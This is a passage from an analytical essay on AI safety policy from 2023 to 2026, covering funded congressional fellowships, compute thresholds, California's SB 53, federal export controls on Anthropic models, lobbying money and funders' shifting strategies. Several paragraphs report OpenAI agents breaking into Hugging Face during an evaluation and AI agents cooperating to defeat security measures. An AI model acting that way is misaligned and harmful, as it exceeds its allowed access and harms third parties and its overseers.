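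The feared loss of all cooperation from AI companies also didn't happen, despite three years of open letters and protests. By September 2026, leaders of companies building frontier models were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. They may have had commercial or legal reasons, and supporting a slowdown in general is easier than accepting a particular law.

Close ties to AI companies probably hurt a safety group more than they used to. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Millman (2026) reports in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that distrust of big technology companies crosses party lines. A safety group that seems to speak for Anthropic or OpenAI starts out facing that distrust.

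### Fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon brought these ties to a much wider audience in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It had effectively created this nonprofit in 2022 and had set aside nearly $3 million for it. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing system and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

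American law allows nonprofits to pay for such fellows, and other organisations also fund them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was funding the fellows. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent.

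Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not select people for their views on long-term risk. But Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. The offices of Blumenthal and one of the other three senators said the senators made their own decisions. A third office said its fellow, who worked on biosecurity, had limited involvement in AI policy.

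Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more worried about what the network wanted. She expected a licensing system to entrench the few companies that could cope with one, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and so help smaller rivals, who build less dangerous systems. Who is right depends mostly on the size threshold for a licence.

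Some of the secrecy was avoidable. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, sent a licensing proposal to members of another policy network and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND explained that the document was not final, which is a normal reason not to publish a draft but a weak one after so many staffers have seen it.

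Other outlets soon gave the story their own slant. Fortune (2023) wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence". Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) presented the story as a scheme to win policies that favoured Silicon Valley, while the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing". So the same fellowships could offend both people who distrusted big business and people who distrusted the left.

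The legitimacy objection applies at least as much to the old advice as to the campaigns that followed. Flynn and Muehlhauser had told longtermists to build skills and contacts quietly and to take government jobs before they knew what to ask for. A suspicious reporter would see anyone who followed that advice as part of a hidden network, but not a protester with a "Pause AI" sign, whose goal is public.

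Zwetsloot and his critics agreed that Congress had far too few staff who understood technology. If safety groups had sent nobody, the companies' lobbyists would probably have supplied more of the expertise. This is a good argument for having fellows, but not for having a single donor with ties to two AI companies pay for so many of them.

### A movement that seeks power

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought resistance of this kind was predictable. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire and fund people who share its worries, and recruits students. Ngo didn't think this was necessarily wrong, and he accepted that nobody gets much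 done without some power. But he thought the community sought power more than most advocacy groups do, because it feels an unusual sense of urgency and responsibility and focuses on elites.

Outsiders can't check a group's motives, so they tend to judge it by how much power it would gain. Ngo saw this defensive reaction in the criticism of billionaire philanthropy, in conspiratorial journalism, and in the rise of a movement to speed up AI and keep it open-source. He expected struggles over AI to get harder as more people realised that control over it is worth fighting for, because the newcomers would include people who are extremely good at winning such fights.

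He suggested working more on informing the public and preventing anyone from gaining too much power. He also thought that, over time, it would matter less whether officials were already worried about AI and more whether they were competent. Most of all, he wanted people to stop believing it was their job to ensure a good outcome. That belief pushes them to control others, who resist, which makes them want still more control.

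Ngo worked at OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any advocacy group. He acknowledged that AI companies seek power too, but thought the public already expected it of them. His job is a reason to read the essay with some suspicion, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

Will Aldred, a commenter, proposed a different remedy, that the community get better at winning power struggles. He admitted that this would be uncooperative. It would also confirm the critics' suspicions. Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, doubted that competence and concern about AI could be neatly separated, since people who still dismiss the risk probably lack some important kind of competence. Ngo agreed, but replied that people who take the risk seriously often lack a different kind, because they are better at abstract ideas than at acting in complicated, fast-moving situations.

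Ngo's advice to inform the public favours open campaigning over quiet influence, but campaigning could make AI safety a partisan issue. A later review, posted below a copy of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, gave the essay a score of zero for this reason. The reviewer thought that any prominent subject becomes partisan in the American electoral system, and that safety campaigners can do little about it. Campaigners need voters to care enough for a law to pass, but the more voters care, the more likely the parties are to take opposite sides.

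## Which of the feared harms of early policy have appeared?

The people who advised waiting feared that early AI laws would be hard to undo, make enemies and drive developers abroad. By December 2026 governments had adopted enough AI policy to test some of these predictions, though only partially, because most of the rules were mild. No government had paused the training of frontier models and Congress had not passed a licensing law, so nobody knows what the strictest proposals of 2023 would have done.

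### A threshold that aged in three years

A law that covers only the most powerful models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are trained. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a company can estimate in advance. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California used the same threshold two years later in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the weaker successor to the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations.

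| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | The Commerce Department could, until President Trump revoked the order |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", which brings duties on testing, security and incidents | The European Commission, which can also add models below the threshold |
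| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26, including later rounds of training | Public reports on new models, incident reports and, for companies with revenue above $500 million, a published safety framework | The state legislature |

Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that this count includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. Most of these models are therefore probably not "frontier models" under SB 53, even though the law was written with companies like Anthropic in mind.

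If Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold, the company still has to publish a safety framework, but the framework only has to cover models above the threshold.

The estimate that Carlsmith cites, that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, gives a rough idea of how fast such a number ages. There were 38 months between Biden's order and Kaplan's article. A model that would have taken 10^26 operations in October 2023 would by then have taken about

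10^26 × 0.5^(38/8) = 3.7 × 10^24.

That is below even the European threshold. The 10^26 threshold also becomes too broad over time, because as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above it that are nowhere near the best. SB 53's revenue limit exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, but it doesn't extend the law to powerful models below the threshold.

Flynn and Karnofsky mostly worried about rules that would do too much, but this law is moving towards doing too little. That doesn't stifle anyone, but it may give officials and voters a false idea of what the law covers.

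An outdated number should also be fairly easy to correct. The European Commission can change its number without a new act of parliament. In California, a state agency must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definition, but the legislature has to make the change. Whether it does in 2027 will be better evidence about lock-in than the number being out of date.

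### Some early policy was easy to undo

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had published a rule that controlled exports of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26. In May, before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

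Governor Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. Its veto is not evidence of how hard the law would have been to repeal.

Executive orders are also the easiest kind of policy to reverse, since the next president can revoke them without anyone's consent. Karnofsky had worried about this in October 2023. So the revocation only partly addresses the worry about lock-in, which was mainly about laws.

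In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The White House had no settled procedure for dealing with such a model. Officials drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily show the government their models 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

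David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review could become licensing, although the draft explicitly ruled out any mandatory licence. This is the same lock-in argument, now made by people who wanted AI to develop faster.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that cancelling the order would make heavy-handed regulation more likely. They wrote that when a serious threat arrived, the government would have only what a White House under great pressure could put together quickly.

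They published this on 26 May. On 2 June Trump signed a version of the order after all. The Federation of American Scientists calls it the first federal review framework for frontier models and says reviews can last up to 30 days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable, which returned on 1 July. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company got approval for a general release in July.

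Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, called this a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner had made the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party. That report argues that the president could secretly let a friendly company release its model while holding up a competitor's. It gives no example of this happening, and says that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

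Sacks's prediction came true in a way, since voluntary review turned into something like licensing within weeks. But the Commerce Department did this with export powers it already had, and cancelling the order for good would not have removed them.

According to the Center for American Progress, the two main kinds of regulation in Biden's order were small compared with what replaced them. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry now longed for rules like Biden's. No one can know whether keeping the old order would have prevented the improvisation of June 2026, but companies would at least have been used to reporting their tests, and officials would have had more practice reading the results.

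The state laws are a better test of lock-in. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, but New York and Illinois have already passed similar laws. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* says the laws in California and New York are starting to work as a national standard for catastrophic risks. Policy choices are harder to change once several states have copied them.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, predicts that the first decisions about how to apply SB 53 will shape California's approach for years. It describes the dilemma behind the 2017 dispute over Flynn's essay, which is that acting early risks entrenching bad policies and acting late risks leaving people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that legislators can use in writing the next law.

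### The first rogue agents fell outside the law

In July 2026, within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply, and that its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. A likely reason is that the law's list of reportable incidents is narrow. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it if someone dies or is hurt, and nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face.

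This resembles 1a3orn's prediction that AI rules would target the wrong danger, but the result was milder. In 1a3orn's story, the rule made a safety researcher waste time on a trivial fault, while California's SB 53 only missed something. There is no sign that it made OpenAI less careful.

The state responded quickly. In September, Newsom signed a law setting up a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI models, and another creating a register of AI auditors. He then ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had worked together to defeat security measures.

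The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set basic safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and expand incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

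Four months after the break-in, officials had proposed closing the gap. This is roughly how Collingridge thought good policy should work, with errors found quickly and corrected easily. But these are only recommendations, and the legislature may reject or weaken them. A series of alarming incidents also did much to speed up the response, and a flaw that didn't make the news might have stayed in the law much longer.

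### The opposition got organised

The predicted backlash has appeared more clearly than any other feared harm. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who oppose strict AI rules. It started with more than $100 million in commitments, about as much as Open Philanthropy gave CSET over seven years. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law.

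In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation partly offsets the industry's financial advantage, but it makes safety campaigns more dependent on a company they want governments to regulate.

Opponents have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Still, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with frontier AI laws that October.

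Lobbying did change what those laws contain. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry and gave up provisions on safety and liability. Resentment of the safety community also played some part in Washington. A source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein dismissed the draft order of May 2026 as "just something doomers wanted".

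It is much harder to say how far safety campaigners caused all this. SB 1047 gave the industry a reason to organise. But state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150 of them, according to LawAI, on subjects such as deepfakes and biased decisions. Only a few of the 150 dealt mainly with catastrophic risk. Companies would have had plenty of reason to block state laws even if no longtermist had ever spoken to a legislator. They also had far more money at stake than in 2016.

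The backlash also has not united everyone who usually dislikes regulation. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement urged him to make testing of advanced models compulsory, days before he cancelled the signing in May 2026. The backlash came mainly from companies and investors, whereas in 2016 Karnofsky had worried most about losing AI researchers' goodwill.

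### Has AI development moved abroad?

There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has driven AI companies out of California. Nine months after it took effect, 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies were in the state, according to Governor Newsom's September 2026 order. Newsom has an obvious interest in quoting this figure, and it doesn't show whether California's share was rising or falling. But a large exodus would have been visible by then.

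SB 53 gives companies little reason to leave California. Publishing a safety framework costs very little for a company with revenue above $500 million, and a company that moved would presumably still want Californian customers. The old prediction was about rules burdensome enough to be worth avoiding, and no American state has adopted one for frontier models.

Europe provides some evidence of a different kind of displacement. In June 2026 GovAI published a study of cases where companies had released frontier models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. The UK has no equivalent of the EU AI Act, so the Act can't be the only reason. The delays affect people who want to use the models, which were mostly being developed in America anyway.

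The strongest restriction so far, on Mythos and Fable, lasted only 19 days, too short for anybody to move a laboratory. But customers who lost access could have switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of such a model as soon as they publish it, so export controls work only at certain points in the supply chain. A longer ban on the best American models might therefore lead users to switch to foreign models well before it led any researchers to move abroad.

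### What happened to the twelve ideas?

Muehlhauser's April 2023 list lets readers check what the advocates got. It is harder to tell whether their advocacy caused it, because other people were always asking for the same things.

SB 53 is the clearest case for the advocates' influence. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm worked on SB 1047, and when Newsom vetoed it, he asked a group of experts for advice on a better bill. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says that SB 53's main provisions drew on that group's report. Encode, which had asked for federal licences in 2023 under the name Encode Justice, was one of SB 53's official sponsors. Without the campaign for SB 1047, there would probably have been no expert group, and either a weaker law or none. But the experts had their own views, so the campaign doesn't account for every provision.

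In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI, and that the order's reporting requirements resembled RAND's proposals. But RAND is a respected adviser to the government with many other funders, and officials may have wanted such requirements anyway.

| Idea | US status in December 2026 | Did the advocacy of 2023 cause it? |
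|---|---|---|
| Control exports of frontier models | Used against two Anthropic models in June 2026; no lasting general rule | Cannot be shown; Mythos's hacking ability was the trigger |
| Require security features on chips | Proposed in Congress; no known general requirement | No result to explain |
| Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Biden's order made owners report large clusters, but Trump revoked it; no licence | Probably helped with the reporting, through RAND |
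| License the development of frontier models | No licensing law; the government has in practice approved some releases | Cannot be shown; the administration had rejected licensing |
| Require information security | SB 53 makes large companies publish how they protect unreleased models, but sets no standard | Probably in part |
| Require testing | Voluntary federal review; California requires published risk assessments and is setting up outside verification | Probably in part in California; cannot be shown for the federal review |
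| Fund alignment research | Small programmes, including one that the National Science Foundation started in 2023 with Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy's money helped directly; lobbying cannot be shown to have |
| Fund research on information security | Some money for cyberdefence; no known large programme against model theft | Cannot be shown |
| Exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law | No exemption; Anthropic asked for a narrow waiver in 2026 | Cannot be shown; the request came from a company |
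| Require incident reports | Law in California, New York and Illinois | Probably in part |
| Clarify liability | No general law; California's legislators gave up liability provisions | Advocates tried and mostly failed |
| Create a means of emergency shutdown | Recommended in California and proposed in Congress; not law | SB 1047 included a version, but the incidents of 2026 revived it |

Ten of the twelve ideas in Muehlhauser's list for "US AI policy" would need a new rule or exemption, and by December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of the ten as a general federal law. Most of the progress came from states, which the list hardly covered.

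The licensing row is a poor match for Muehlhauser's list, although it looks like a success. He wanted companies to need a licence before developing a frontier model. The administration steps in when a company is about to release one, and by then thieves could have stolen it or the company's researchers could have used it to build something more powerful. His list also assumed published rules that a company could follow.

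The antitrust request, one of the less prominent ideas, has become urgent. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman answered that they didn't have to wait for one. Muehlhauser had seen this legal problem three years before the companies had much to agree on, but nobody had solved it since.

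Berger and Oehlsen include SB 53 among the proposals they consider valuable, along with a bipartisan federal bill that had not passed. Two newer federal bills may do better. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum for AI regulation, and a SAFE AI Act with sponsors from both parties. They still thought the states offered the best chance of fast action. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature from January 2027 on the shutdown power and the other recommendations.

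## How much of the caution survives?

Longtermists have kept some of their caution about AI policy. In 2025 the field still had far more researchers than lobbyists, and one of the first groups to lobby Congress about an AI catastrophe ran out of money. Some of the old arguments for waiting also have new supporters, including people who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

### Three researchers for every advocate

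In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe wrote a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, arguing that people worried about AI should move staff and money from research to advocacy. He had an interest in that conclusion, because he ran the Center for AI Policy, a group set up in 2023 to lobby for a licensing law, and he used his first post to ask for donations.

Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers in US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He looked through organisations' websites and some LinkedIn profiles and sorted people by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups based on his estimate of what their teams did. He left out government employees, technical safety researchers and people who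 recruit or raise money for the field.

Job titles are a weak guide to what people do in Washington, where a policy analyst may spend much of the week briefing congressional staff. Green-Lowe calculated that even if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional, the ratio of research to advocacy would still be nearly three to one. But the tenth was a guess, he made snap judgments about who worked on AI governance, and he would show his list only to people with a good reason to see it.

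He excluded his own staff of ten, who were about to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. He also excluded the 22 people at Epoch AI, and counting them as researchers raises it to 4.0. In both cases, researchers still outnumber advocates by more than three to one.

Green-Lowe thought there should be more advocates than researchers because research mostly helps by making advocates more effective. A building site with 1,000 workers can use a full-time surveyor, but two friends building a house should both pick up hammers. This argument is persuasive if extra advocates remain about as useful as the first ones. Suppose the field's influence is *A* × √*R*, where *A* is the number of advocates and *R* the number of researchers, so that doubling the advocates doubles the influence but doubling the researchers adds only 41%. The table compares this invented formula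 with two others, keeping the total number of people the same.

| Influence | Best split | Influence of the 2025 split, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| *A* × √*R* | 2 advocates per researcher | 50% |
| *A* × *R* | 1 advocate per researcher | 68% |
| √*A* × *R* | 2 researchers per advocate | 95% |

In the last case, extra advocates hinder one another, perhaps because congressional staff have little time for AI, and the field in 2025 was already close to the best split.

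More advocates would also do more damage if they were promoting a harmful law. Green-Lowe replied that some policies were clearly good, such as requiring a company to get a second opinion from, say, an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. He thought the caution in Muehlhauser's "tentative" support for regulation in 2023 was no longer sensible by 2025.

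He put the industry's cost of complying with his policies at about $1 billion a year. A 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, at $1 million a life, would be worth

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion.

That is a good answer to people who think regulation costs too much. But those who advised waiting mainly feared that a law might make a catastrophe more likely. By the same arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of causing a billion deaths would cost $1 trillion, so the size of the stakes doesn't show whether a law would raise or lower the risk.

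Green-Lowe agreed with the old advice that federal laws are hard to undo, but saw this as a reason to lobby Congress. Congress rarely repeals its own laws, so a good one passed now should still be in force when AI becomes most dangerous. He also thought Congress might have acted in spring 2023, when warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman alarmed its members, but that the safety movement had neither a bill nor a network of lobbyists ready. If he was right, years of preparation had not given the movement what it needed to use that opportunity.

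One reader agreed with his arguments but still considered research very important because the field didn't have good enough answers. The reader added that the sooner one expects advanced AI, the more sense it makes to proceed without them.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. The Center needed at least $1.6 million a year, and by May 2025 it had about $150,000. That June it stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It said restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

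Green-Lowe had unsuccessfully asked eight funders and donors for money, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. None specifically criticized the Center's work. They told him they had found more promising projects, politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or other people had advised them against funding the Center. In 2024, by contrast, several donors had given at least $100,000 after a half-hour call.

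Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at the Center, was more self-critical in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025). Williams wrote that the Center had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. The staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. Williams began the post believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but people who knew the funders said the Center's own failings mattered more, and Williams came to partly agree.

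Williams still thought funders demanded too much of advocacy groups, for much the same reasons that the head of the Long-Term Future Fund had given in 2022. So the old caution probably contributed to the closure, but not every funder shared it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds AI safety work, had supported the Center and several other lobbying groups.

Some commenters suspected a conflict of interest because several big donors had invested in AI companies or had close ties to investors. One cited Jaan Tallinn as a counterexample, since he was an early investor in Anthropic but had also funded groups that wanted to slow AI down, including the Center. Another commenter, who worked in government relations, thought press coverage like Politico's had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. None of them had direct evidence of why a particular funder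 refused.

American tax law is another obstacle. Donors can't deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and foundations often can't give to them at all. Williams's best guess was that such groups received about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all AI safety spending, but the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 15%.

That estimate soon looked out of date. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action in February 2026 was as large as Williams's figure for a whole year, although it paid for election campaigns, not meetings with congressional staff. By October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the safety side's campaign groups as a major source of money in the midterm elections. Leading the Future, their main opponent, had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) also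 reported the surge. Whatever the older funders thought, some people who feared an AI catastrophe were clearly no longer holding back from politics.

### What the main funder now supports

Open Philanthropy's position changed less than this spending might suggest. In November 2024 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that frontier AI companies needed "substantial regulatory guardrails". But most of the funder's money in the field still went to training people and producing basic knowledge, with less going to advocacy for particular measures. He said the funder was very uncertain about how large the risks were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. He had given a similar reason for caution in 2020.

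His team spent almost no time advocating policies itself. It paid many groups to develop, debate and promote them, and some of these groups wanted nearly opposite things. Funding such varied groups makes one mistaken idea less likely to dominate the field, but some of their efforts may cancel out.

In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen set out what the funder looked for in a law. They wanted regulation to be proportionate to the risk and supported by both parties. They often found rules against smaller harms too restrictive, and were sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst dangers. Unlike Karnofsky in 2016, they thought governments already had many powers they should be using.

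The two bills they considered valuable were mild. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. According to Green-Lowe, the federal bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, dealt with weapons of mass destruction and did nothing about AI that might escape human control. Neither bill resembles the licences for developing frontier models that Muehlhauser had tentatively supported in 2023.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered money to develop policies in enough detail for officials to debate and adopt them. It also offered money for strategy research and training. One criterion was whether applicants had identified the main ways their project could go wrong, so Muehlhauser's old worry about harmful grants had become a standard part of the application.

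In July 2026 the funder appointed its first managing director of public policy, Caleb Watney, who had run a Washington think tank. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he was taking over US AI policy from Muehlhauser and would also oversee the funder's government relations. Watney wanted philanthropy to ensure there were "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate them. The funder had said something similar when it helped create CSET in 2019, but it now has a senior executive whose whole job is public policy.

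The funder also began to spend much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from late summer 2026, gave the reason that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The funder had committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Those totals don't show how much went to policy, but much of the extra money still pays for research. The largest grant named in the announcement, $160 million, was for research on alignment. Another $68 million went to the research group Epoch AI, and Muehlhauser was one of the two people who recommended it.

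### A regulation sceptic who expects superintelligence

Dean Ball, the lead writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. Yet in September 2025 he told Wiblin that most proposals for governing it were premature. "You can do small things now, but you can't take big ambitious steps yet," he said.

Like Flynn, Ball worries about path dependence. He thinks an early law might address rogue AI when the greater danger is that a few companies become too powerful. It might also give authority to an agency that the AI industry later captures, or make it harder to publish open models, even though such models could spread power more widely. But he isn't sure that open models are good either. He says nobody yet knows whether AI companies will become more like utilities or like Standard Oil, the oil monopoly that the US government broke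 up in 1911. This is also sign uncertainty, but about economic questions that hardly came up in the advice of 2016 to 2021.

Ball makes exceptions, as Flynn did. In government he worked on rules that require companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers and the sequences they order. If companies screen only orders of 50 or more genetic letters, a terrorist can order pieces of 49 and join them. Ball would therefore add other defences, such as intelligence work and monitoring for outbreaks, and accept that none of them is perfect. Green-Lowe's group had backed a bill to fund similar customer checks, so a lobbyist for strong AI laws and a sceptic of them agreed on at least one measure.

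Ball's position leaves out other parts of the old reasoning. He doesn't ask people to keep quiet or wait for a small group of strategy researchers to find the answers. He has written federal policy himself, and he expects to learn mainly by watching how the technology develops. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, after new "reasoning models" impressed him. SB 53 was also weaker, so it is unclear how much the new evidence changed his mind.

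How long he can keep watching depends on his own forecast. If superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in each year, an 80% to 90% chance within 20 years leaves only a 32% to 45% chance that it will not have arrived after ten. A ten-year wait is therefore too long, because in the earlier model of acting or waiting, even an advocate who was certain to learn the answer needed at least a 47% chance of still being able to act. A two-year wait leaves a 79% to 85% chance, which is just enough even if study has only a one-in-four chance of giving an answer.

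This assumes that nobody can legislate once superintelligence exists. Ball doubts that such an AI could instantly do whatever it wanted, so he may expect lawmakers to have more time. Even so, his forecast fits a series of short waits much better than the open-ended preparation of 2021.

### Reform without a deadline

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question the deadline. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence.

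They share Flynn's reluctance to bet on one picture of the future, but they want to reform institutions now rather than wait. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Building resilience avoids much of the old uncertainty about which laws would help. Better protection against cyberattacks, for example, is useful whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or a rogue AI.

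If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, the crunch time that Muehlhauser pictured in 2021 may never come, and people will have more chances to notice and correct a bad law. Longtermists who expect AI to improve itself rapidly will find this view too relaxed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a company's own test, so slow adoption of AI elsewhere would not have stopped them, though stronger security at Hugging Face might have.
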